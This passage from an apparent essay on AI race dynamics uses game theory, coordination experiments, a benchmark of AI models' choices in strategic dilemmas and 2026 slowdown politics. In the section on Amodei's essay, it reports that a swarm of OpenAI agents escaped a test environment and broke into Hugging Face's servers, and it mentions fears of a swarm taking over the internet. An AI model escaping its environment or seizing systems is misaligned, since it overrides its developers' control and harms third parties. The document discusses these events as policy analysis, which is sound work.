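| 3 | 82% | 42% |
| 5 | 90% | 71% |
| 6 | 92% | 77% |
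| 10 | 96% | 87% |

If a single company that races could spoil the result, each of the six signatories of the White House Accord would need to be about 92% confident that each of the others would not race. Any company near the frontier but outside the accord would raise that figure.

Whether each party might defect independently of the others matters as much as the number of parties. If a single law decides what all ten companies do, each company needs only a two-thirds chance that the law will hold in order to cooperate. Van Damme and Carlsson describe a stag hunt in which each hunter has a small, separate chance of meeting a hare too tempting to ignore. A small group can still hunt the stag, but if each hunter's chance of temptation stays fixed as the group grows, the group eventually becomes too large to do so.

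Whether one defector can ruin an AI agreement depends on what the others fear. If they fear a loss of control, one reckless developer could undo everyone else's restraint, but only if it could build a very advanced system. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, again with σ at 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time if they start level, 38% if it starts 0.2 behind, and 3% if it starts 0.5 behind. The leaders can ignore a rival that is far behind for a while, though a long pause gives it time to catch up. If they fear losing customers, a small company that races takes few of them, while one large rival may take enough to end the arrangement. Shared incident reports would keep most of their value even if one company refused to join.

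### How a little distrust spreads

Real parties have different payoffs, so their thresholds differ, and a few may race whatever the others do. Suppose 10% of a large group always race. The other 90% have thresholds spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and each compares its threshold with the share of the group it expects to hold back.

At first, the parties expect 90% of the group to hold back. That is too low for the 18% with thresholds above 0.9, so they race, and the racing share rises from 10% to 28%. The rest can work this out and now expect only 72% to hold back. Everyone with a threshold above 0.72 therefore races too, which brings the racing share to about 60%. The remaining 40% is too few for even the most trusting party, so everyone races. The parties can reason through all these steps before anyone has trained a model.

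If the thresholds run from 0.3 to 0.8 instead, no one else starts racing, because the most suspicious of the ordinary parties needs 80% of the group to hold back, and 90% do. This group can tolerate up to 20% who always race, but at 25% everyone ends up racing. In the first group, even if only 1% always raced, the racing share would climb to 3%, 7%, 15%, 30% and 60%, and then to everyone. Removing the most reckless party may therefore achieve little if others are almost as quick to race.

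In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) proved a version of this argument for two states deciding whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. A state that builds pays a cost c, which only that state knows, and gains µ if its rival stays unarmed. A state that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses d, which is larger than any possible c. A state whose cost is below µ builds regardless of what its rival does. Any other state does best if neither builds, but will build if it is sure that its rival will.

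The two costs are independent, and both states know how likely each cost is. F(c) is the probability that a state's cost is c or less. By the theorem, if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, both states build with certainty, however small µ is (that is, however rare the states that always build are). If this condition fails and µ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which states sometimes refrain from building.

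For example, suppose d is 10, µ is 0.1, and costs are equally likely anywhere between 0 and 8. F(c) × d is then 1.25c, so the condition holds. Only 1.25% of states would always build, but fear of them makes a state build if its cost is below about 0.22, which raises the chance that a given state builds to 2.8%. Repeating this step raises the chance to 4.7%, then 7.1%, and eventually 100%. The chain breaks if too few states have low costs to frighten the rest.

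When doubts are small, distrust has to be mutual for this spiral to start. Baliga and Sjöström note that it cannot occur if everyone knows what one of the two states wants. Larger doubts can lead to conflict even if only one state's aims are uncertain. In the model in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), a state that everyone knows to be peaceful still ends up in conflict if it doubts its rival enough, because the rival expects it to act on those doubts. For example, A can stop a spiral that would have grown from a 1% doubt by being completely open about its aims. But under the payoffs in the first table, A will race if it thinks there is a 40% chance that B always races, however open A has been.

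Talk can also stop the spiral, even though every state has a reason to call itself peaceful, since it wants its rival to stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which the states most determined to build and the truly peaceful ones both call themselves doves. The states in between, which care most about matching their rival's choice, call themselves hawks. If both states call themselves hawks, both refrain, because each now knows that the other does not always build. If one calls itself a hawk and the other a dove, both build. If both call themselves doves, the peaceful ones refrain and the determined ones build.

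Exchanging messages can prevent an arms race because the states between the peaceful and the determined identify themselves. Those states had spread fear of the determined few to everyone else. A peaceful state that receives the message "dove" still runs some risk, but accepts it as long as determined states are rare. If they are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from 100% to nearly zero. However, the states could also ignore each other's messages and build as before, and such talk does not help in a prisoner's dilemma.

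### When nobody is sure which game it is

The states in that model doubt each other's motives. AI developers are also unsure about facts that affect them all, such as how likely an accident is if one of them races ahead. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied this second kind of doubt in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. In a "global game", chance picks the payoffs from a range of possibilities, and each player observes them with a small error. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two choices each, rational players have to make the risk-dominant choice as the error shrinks towards zero.

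Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, applied the idea to two states that are slightly unsure whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The two tables of the running example fit their conditions. Suppose the first table applies if an accident is likely and the second if it is not, and each party makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the risk. A party with a very low estimate knows that the second table applies, so it races. A party with a slightly higher estimate thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival's estimate is lower than its own. If everyone with a lower estimate races, this party's trust is at most 50%. It needs 67%, so it races too. The same reasoning applies to each higher estimate in turn. Both parties therefore race even if both are certain that the first table applies, and even if each is certain that the other is certain.

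No chief executive reasons through fifty layers of what a rival thinks she thinks, and Acharya and Ramsay prefer to read these layers as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how their counterparts see them. The chain of reasoning also depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from holding back alone were 1.5 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 1/3, and a 50% chance that the rival will hold back would be more than enough to justify doing the same.

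Larger groups are more fragile here as well. In van Damme and Carlsson's stag hunt, a share of the stag is worth 1, and hunters have slightly inaccurate estimates of what a hare is worth. Two hunters go for the stag if a hare seems to be worth less than 1/2. If the hunt needs all ten members of a group, they go for the stag only if a hare seems to be worth less than 1/10. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the main result to any number of players and choices, but the outcome may then depend on the details of the errors in the players' estimates. Predicting the outcome for six AI companies would require information about those errors that nobody has.

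Public information weakens the argument further. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list the criticism that something everyone can see, such as a market price, may help players coordinate and so bring back both equilibria. A risk assessment that all frontier developers read together could do the same for AI. Giving each developer the same assessment in private would help less, because none would know what the others had read.

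Talk is less promising when the doubt is about shared facts. Acharya and Ramsay found that if only one side can speak and has a limited set of messages, talk changes nothing in their model. Under some conditions it also fails when both sides can send one of two messages. Talking may therefore help rivals who doubt each other's motives more than rivals who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Those who disagree about the danger may do better to look for evidence that both accept.

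### When precautions look like threats

Parties can also create distrust by protecting themselves. In what Jervis calls the security dilemma, many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that the fleet could only be a weapon against Britain. In AI, a developer might build a larger data centre purely as insurance in case a rival breaks an agreement, but the rival can't see why it was built.

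People caught in this dilemma can overlook the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway there, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build. An AI strategy has the same gap if it considers only whether one's own side leads, the rival leads or both race.

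The dilemma gets worse when a party assumes that its own good intentions are obvious. At a Senate hearing in 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt targeted should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis explains that a state that thinks everyone knows it is peaceful will take a rival's alarm as proof of guilt, although the rival may simply be afraid.

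The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in a 1997 article and a 2005 book how such mistrust can arise even among states that reason correctly. In his account, some states want only security and others want to expand, and no state can be sure which kind it faces. Each judges the others by what it observes, and a state that becomes suspicious enough acts aggressively, even if it would much prefer peace.

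We can put numbers on this using the updating rule in Acemoglu and Wolitzky. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B always races, and otherwise expects B to hold back. A's trust is then 80%, well above the threshold. Suppose also that B always looks as if it is racing when it is, and looks that way 10% of the time when it is holding back, perhaps because it is taking a precaution. If A sees B apparently racing, A's estimate of the probability that B always races rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%. A's trust drops to 29%, so A races. If B was only taking a precaution, A has misjudged B despite reasoning correctly.

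Kydd argued that tragedies of this kind are a small share of conflicts, especially when information is good. He saw the early Cold War as mainly a reasonable American response to a Soviet Union that might well have wanted to expand. The example above supports his view up to a point, since 71% of the alarms come from a B that always races, and that share would rise to 93% if precautions looked like racing only 2% of the time. But the result depends on how common real racers are. If A's initial doubt is 5% and precautions again look like racing 10% of the time, an alarm leaves A's trust at 66%, just below the threshold, and about two-thirds of the resulting races would be mistakes.

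Repeated dealings can make mistakes more damaging. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish misperception, in which a party misreads its rival's actions, from misunderstanding, in which a party does not know how its rival read its own actions. Suppose B holds back, but A misreads this as racing and races in response. If B knows about the misreading, it can make sense of A's reaction, and in their model two peaceful parties eventually learn to cooperate. If B does not know, A's reaction looks like unprovoked aggression, and the two can stay in conflict permanently. This danger remains substantial even when misreadings are very rare. If a company tells its rival what alarmed it, both therefore have a better chance of recovering from a false alarm.

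### When distrust is mistaken and when it is warranted

If B races only because it fears that A will, A can be right to expect a race and still be helping to cause it. A's distrust is better justified if B would race even with proof that A was holding back, because trying to reassure B would then only leave A vulnerable.

The 1930s are the standard warning against too much trust. Jervis writes that the British, partly because of how they understood the causes of the First World War, were inclined to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. In 1935 Britain signed a naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British fleet. Baliga and Sjöström call Hitler's approach an "insincere dovish strategy", since he signed treaties he did not intend to keep. The British policy might have calmed a frightened rival, but Hitler used the time it gave him to arm.

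Distrust can also outlast its causes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research by Nunn and Wantchekon, who found lower trust today among members of African ethnic groups that slave traders had raided heavily. And trust that is justified now may not stay justified. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that sincerely supports an agreement may later turn against it. An AI company may do the same if it changes its chief executive or runs short of money.

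A cannot know whether B will hold back, so its choice depends on how much it would lose from each mistake. A loses 2 by trusting a party that races and 1 by distrusting a party that would have held back, so it has reason to lean towards suspicion. The balance changes if B's payoffs count too. Together they get 3 instead of 8 if A races while B holds back, and 3 instead of 4 if A holds back while B races. An adviser who cared equally about both parties would tell A to hold back at any trust above 1/6. Between 1/6 and 2/3, racing is sensible for A but lowers their combined payoff on average. At a trust of 0.5, for example, holding back would lose A 0.5 on average and gain B 2.5.

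## What do people do when they face this choice in experiments?

People cooperate more often in assurance games when the trust threshold is low, but the threshold predicts their choices only roughly. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants and then ran their own. In its main version, 70 students played 16 assurance games in every round for 15 rounds. They changed partners each round and could not talk. Two players who cooperated got 90 points each, and two who did not got 60 each. The other payoffs differed between games, and so did the thresholds. Six of the 16 games gave these results:

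| Trust threshold | Points for cooperating alone | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 40 | 84% | 97% |
| 44% | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| 47% | 20 | 59% | 40% |
| 67% | 10 | 44% | 10% |
| 80% | 40 | 60% | 50% |
| 91% | 10 | 40% | 9% |

The running example also has a threshold of 67%. In the students' version, 44% cooperated at the start, too few to make cooperation the more profitable choice, and by the last round only one in ten still did. Where the threshold was 24%, cooperation was more profitable from the start and became almost universal. But the same payoffs could lead to different outcomes. In another game with a threshold of about 44%, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

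The game with a threshold of 80% stands out because half the students were still cooperating at the end. A student who cooperated alone in that game got 40 points, compared with 10 in the game with a threshold of 67%. Two other experiments indicate that this difference may matter more than you would expect from the threshold.

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) had 192 people each play one of three assurance games for 75 rounds. In all three, cooperating was the better choice only if one's partner was at least 80% likely to cooperate, but failing to match one's partner cost more in some games than in others. Groups reached the worse outcome faster and more often when a mismatch cost more, probably because players then had a stronger reason to do what they expected others to do. But *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* reports that people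 cooperated just as often even when mismatches became more costly, as long as the relative riskiness of the two choices stayed the same. Their behaviour changed sharply when the relative riskiness changed.

A choice's riskiness here means the gap between its best and worst payoffs. In the students' game with the 80% threshold, cooperating brought between 40 and 90 points and defecting between 60 and 85. In the game with the 67% threshold, the ranges were 10 to 90 and 60 to 65, so cooperating was far riskier relative to defecting. Reducing the loss to an AI company that holds back alone may therefore help cooperation more than its effect on the threshold suggests.

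### Large groups and pairs

The best-known experiment on larger groups is in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991) describes the design. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

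If the only options are an effort of 7 or 1, choosing 7 makes sense when there is at least a 50% chance that everybody else will choose it too. Someone in a pair therefore needs to be at least 50% sure of the other person, while someone in a group of 15 needs to be about 95% sure of each of the other 14. By the tenth round, 72% of the students chose 1, and the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups.

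The experimenters then made effort free. In the first round 84% of students chose an effort of 7, and by the fifth round 96% did, so they clearly understood the game. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. When two students stayed together, 90% of students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When students changed partners every round, effort drifted with no clear trend, so pairs benefited from staying together as well as from the small group size.

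Large groups can also do better if one person cannot spoil the result. In another experiment by Van Huyck and his colleagues, payoffs depended on the middle effort in a group of nine. With minor exceptions, the groups settled at the middle effort from their first round instead of falling to the lowest effort. An AI agreement that can survive a few defectors may therefore stay close to its initial level of compliance.

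### How groups recover

In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2004 working paper, published in 2006), Brandts and Cooper studied how groups escape the worse outcome. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland formed "firms" of four, and each chose how many hours to work, from 0 to 40 in steps of ten. Each hour cost the worker 5 units of play money. Everyone received a bonus for each hour worked by whoever worked least in their firm.

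For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6. If all four were working 0 hours, a player who considered moving up to 10 had to be 94% sure of each of the other three. Most firms got stuck, and the lowest effort was 0 in 71% of cases. The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14, which cut the trust needed in each colleague to about 85%, 79% or 71%. (Brandts and Cooper print 76% for the last figure, but their payoffs give 71%.)

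All three bonus increases raised effort, and the largest worked no better than the smallest. Firms that paused for the same announcement but kept a bonus of 6 did not recover. When the experimenters later cut the bonus from 14 to 10 or even 6, effort stayed high. Waiting 20 rounds before raising the bonus weakened the effect but did not remove it.

The largest bonus did not work best, which suggests that the threshold was not all that mattered. Brandts and Cooper conclude that players mainly used the increase as a cue for when to change. Nearly all of them raised their effort when it came, and those who raised it only a little tended to follow those who raised it a lot. They could follow because they saw how many hours each colleague had worked. In a related experiment, where players saw only the lowest effort, firms recovered much less often.

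A modest incentive given to all AI companies at once may therefore work as well as a generous one. Reporting what each company does would also help, because a report only that somebody broke the rules doesn't show which companies kept them. Experience with similar problems may help too. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) found that people who played a series of similar assurance games settled on the better outcome once a convention emerged.

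### A race between two companies

Players in the experiments above could not get ahead of each other, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a race in which they could. The researchers recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

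Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, so a winner who played Unsafe half the time in the 60% version faced a 30% risk.

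If each player had to choose one kind of move for the whole race, Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas would give the following average payoffs. Alongside them are the trust thresholds they imply and the share of Unsafe moves that people actually made from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe alone | Unsafe alone | Both Unsafe | Trust threshold | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
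| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | none | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 3% | 56% |

The 10% version is a deadlock, because both players do better if both race. The other two are assurance games, and the 60% version has almost the same threshold as the running example. Raising the maximum risk to 90% cuts the threshold to 3%, yet people played Unsafe just as often.

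Players could mix Safe and Unsafe moves, and against a rival who always played Safe, a single Unsafe move was enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one move carried a 10% risk and raised the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. Players therefore had an incentive to cheat a little at every level of risk, much as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where precautions vary on a sliding scale.

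Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected people to play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither hypothesis.

The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results. People played Unsafe more often in this version, but its participants also differed from the others. For example, 69% were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics, the difference in how often people played Unsafe was no longer statistically significant.

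### Copying a rival and falling behind

The findings that attracted more interest came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not commit to testing beforehand. This can turn up coincidences as well as real effects. If researchers test 20 patterns that do not exist, on average one will pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. A new experiment would have to confirm these findings before anyone could rely on them.

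The analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the main regressions, the most robust predictor of an Unsafe move was whether the rival had played Unsafe in the previous round. The odds of an Unsafe move are its probability divided by the probability of a Safe one. In one of the simpler regressions, these odds were 2.4 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe (the coefficient is 0.863, and e^0.863 ≈ 2.4). A player who would choose Unsafe 50% of the time after a Safe move by the rival would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. In the most detailed regression, the corresponding figure was 1.8 times for a player who had just played Safe and was roughly level with the rival.

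This need not mean that players copied their rivals. A reckless player may provoke Unsafe moves from a rival but would have kept playing Unsafe anyway, so the rival's moves would predict the player's next move without causing it. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran a preplanned model that gives each pair its own general tendency to play Unsafe. In that model, the odds of an Unsafe move rose by a factor of only 1.3, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

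The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, each step by which a player trailed multiplied the odds of an Unsafe move by about 1.3, but only if both players had just played Safe. The same regression implies that if both had just played Unsafe, the player in front was more likely to play Unsafe again. The effect of trailing was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the regression left out players' first-round choices.

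The risk in this experiment was also private. A setback hurt only players who had made Unsafe moves and then won or tied. An AI catastrophe would hurt rivals and bystanders too, which makes racing more tempting because the racer bears only part of the harm. But people who care about others might be more careful if their choices could hurt everyone. It is unclear from this experiment which effect would be stronger.

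### What AI models choose

Officials facing such a choice may ask an AI model for advice. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios derived from a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

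Each model played both sides. Overall, the models chose the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61% of the time, but they differed widely.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

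Several models cooperated less often in the assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma, although cooperation is an equilibrium only in the assurance game. Their answers also depended on how Cobben and colleagues described the problem. When given only the payoffs, without a story, models chose the self-interested option in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An official who describes a situation to a model in words may therefore get different advice than a colleague who enters a table of payoffs.

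Cobben and colleagues also told six of the models about arrangements that might help. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, from 62%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points on average, and they made outcomes worse in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Many models went straight when told that the other driver would swerve, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

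The score measures the joint outcome, not the risk to a side that holds back alone, so a high score does not show that a model would advise one side well. The model the rival consults may also matter, because scores were 6 points lower on average when different models played each other. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently. The results give little basis for guessing how, because more capable models did not consistently choose better.

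### From students to companies and states

The students in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session, and the race experiment paid a bonus of at most £5. Executives and ministers would think harder about decisions worth billions, but carelessness did not cause the students' failures, since they chose the highest effort as soon as it was free. Risk aversion did not explain the results in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment either. In a second version, points raised the chance of winning a fixed $35, a method designed to make attitudes to risk irrelevant, and people behaved much the same.

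Real organisations face similar problems. Brandts and Cooper cite a study of Continental Airlines, where one late flight could delay many others by tying up gates and staff. In the mid-1990s the airline introduced a company-wide bonus for on-time arrivals, which gave employees reason to expect effort from colleagues elsewhere, and its performance recovered. But Continental's managers could offer everyone the same bonus at once. A government could do something similar for the AI companies in its own country, but no one has that authority over both the United States and China.

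Most of these experiments also kept players from talking, whereas companies and states can negotiate, make promises and sign treaties, so the experiments may overstate how often real rivals fail to coordinate. In other ways coordination was easier for the players, because they knew the exact payoffs and soon saw the results of each round. AI developers disagree about the size of the risk and cannot reliably observe what their rivals are doing. The firms in Brandts and Cooper's experiment could also recover after ten bad rounds because those rounds had cost them only a little money, whereas an AI race that ends in catastrophe may leave no chance to try again.

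## Why do companies, governments and citizens within one country distrust each other over AI?

The people in those experiments were strangers. American AI companies, officials and voters have a history with each other, and by late 2026 each group could name something another had done as a reason for suspicion. Most of these quarrels are about motives. They affect coordination because a party that doubts another's motives will usually also think it less likely to hold back.

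### The July petition and the September plan

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition of 28 July, wanted the tools for a slowdown in case, as Fortune (2026) put it, one ever becomes necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. The petition had 1,134 signatures at launch and 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did several of Anthropic's founders. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without it, rivals can end up racing even when each privately prefers restraint.

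Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its wording. But the companies had disagreed for the rest of July. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a plan from Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Ten days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, argued for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison counts 235 companies, including OpenAI but not Anthropic, behind a letter supporting such models. The letter also defended distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, while Amodei wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

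By early September, some of the industry's scientists wanted more than tools. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, echoed the warning.

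Amodei published his essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that if a slowdown gave researchers even one or two more years, they could greatly reduce the risk.

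Anthropic immediately committed to the first of Amodei's three steps, admitting embedded evaluators, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. The second step was coordination within democratic countries, where companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. The third was agreement with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible agreement. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself.

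*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the former xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). At 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

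The government's reply was hostile. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he called the companies' concerns "a hoax" in a phone call with Huang at a conference on 14 September (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary, but PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he gave no specifics and blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces".

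### Rivals who stand to gain from a slowdown

Each company fears that its rivals would use a slowdown to get ahead. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. A company that would hold back once it had that assurance is in an assurance game, though Martin calls the situation a kind of prisoner's dilemma.

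*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that some American businesses use cheap open-weight models from China, partly to save money and partly to avoid depending on frontier developers that may later compete with them. China would probably not join a voluntary slowdown, so a government that wanted to enforce one at home might restrict Chinese models. These businesses would then lose their alternative to the four leading companies that proposed the slowdown. They could therefore expect Amodei's plan to hurt them, and object to it, even if they believed everything in his essay.

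Rivals also disagree about who should do the checking. Amodei named METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, as a possible evaluator. Olson reports that sceptics in the industry consider METR unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. OpenAI still brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but a company may accept an outside investigator after an accident and object to giving the same organisation a permanent desk in its offices.

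### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Amodei of attempting it, meaning that the leading companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both argued that a slowdown arranged by the leaders could preserve their lead.

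People who want stricter regulation than Sacks does also make this charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic", which was leading the race when he made them. Anthropic wants the government to require tests and audits that the company already carries out, so its rivals would bear most of the cost of change. Karpf would prefer regulators to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

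Part of Amodei's plan fits the charge. He wants to limit the rate of progress, which suits a company in the lead better than a cap on capability would. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the danger that worries him most is AI that improves itself too fast for people to control, and limiting the pace is an obvious remedy for that, whichever company is ahead.

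The endorsements from Altman, Musk and Hassabis count against the idea that Amodei was simply protecting Anthropic's lead, since they had no reason to help Anthropic stay ahead of them. They may have had a reason to keep all four companies ahead of everyone else, so the charge is more plausible against the group than against Anthropic alone. Berkowitz suggests they could also have wanted to avoid harsher restrictions by slowing down on their own terms. Members of Congress were pressing for action before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

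Trump and Sacks made different accusations. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks thought the regulation would protect them. A single rule could ruin weak companies and protect strong ones, but it could hardly both ruin and protect Anthropic.

Sacks also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". An insincere company would fail this test, but so would a sincere one that was afraid of holding back alone. Sacks made a stronger point when he said that the companies did not need permission to be careful. Altman agreed that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules.

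Sacks added that the companies wanted to slow down partly because they could be sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He meant this as a reason to doubt them, but the risk of being sued also makes racing less attractive, so it is a reason to believe they would keep a promise to slow down.

### Share offerings and sincere warnings

Several of Amodei's critics accept that he is sincere. The investor Gavin Baker said so while pointing out that his proposals would help Anthropic's business in the long run. But the critics doubt whether he will stand by his warnings when they conflict with the company's commercial interests.

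Those interests are enormous. In mid-September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Olson reports that it hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Karpf concludes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI had just announced that it would not go public in 2026. Altman said that it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Karpf trusts Altman less than Amodei, yet by Karpf's own test Altman had shown more worry. The test is rough, because a company can postpone a share offering for other reasons, and Karpf describes OpenAI as losing to Anthropic at the time.

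Defenders of Anthropic can reply that a company has to stay near the frontier to influence it, and that this takes money. Amodei describes the company's approach as a "middle way" that would show a careful developer can also succeed commercially. But this defence would justify almost any investment. It is more convincing if Anthropic says in advance what would make it stop and somebody else can check whether that has happened.

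AI shares fell on the first trading day after the four leaders spoke, which suggests that investors expected a slowdown to reduce the industry's total earnings. This is some evidence against the view that the warnings were mere advertising. It doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because a leading company could accept a smaller market in return for a safer position in it. Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares, so there was no share price to indicate what investors thought of its own prospects.

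A share offering may matter more for its effect on a company's future conduct than as a clue to its past motives. Martin expects the markets to push against restraint even if executives sincerely want it. Once a company is publicly traded, a promise to slow down can cost its new shareholders money within hours, while the added safety benefits everyone and may take years to show. A rival that considers this should think the company less likely to keep its promise than when the founders had only private investors to persuade.

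### Why companies distrust the government

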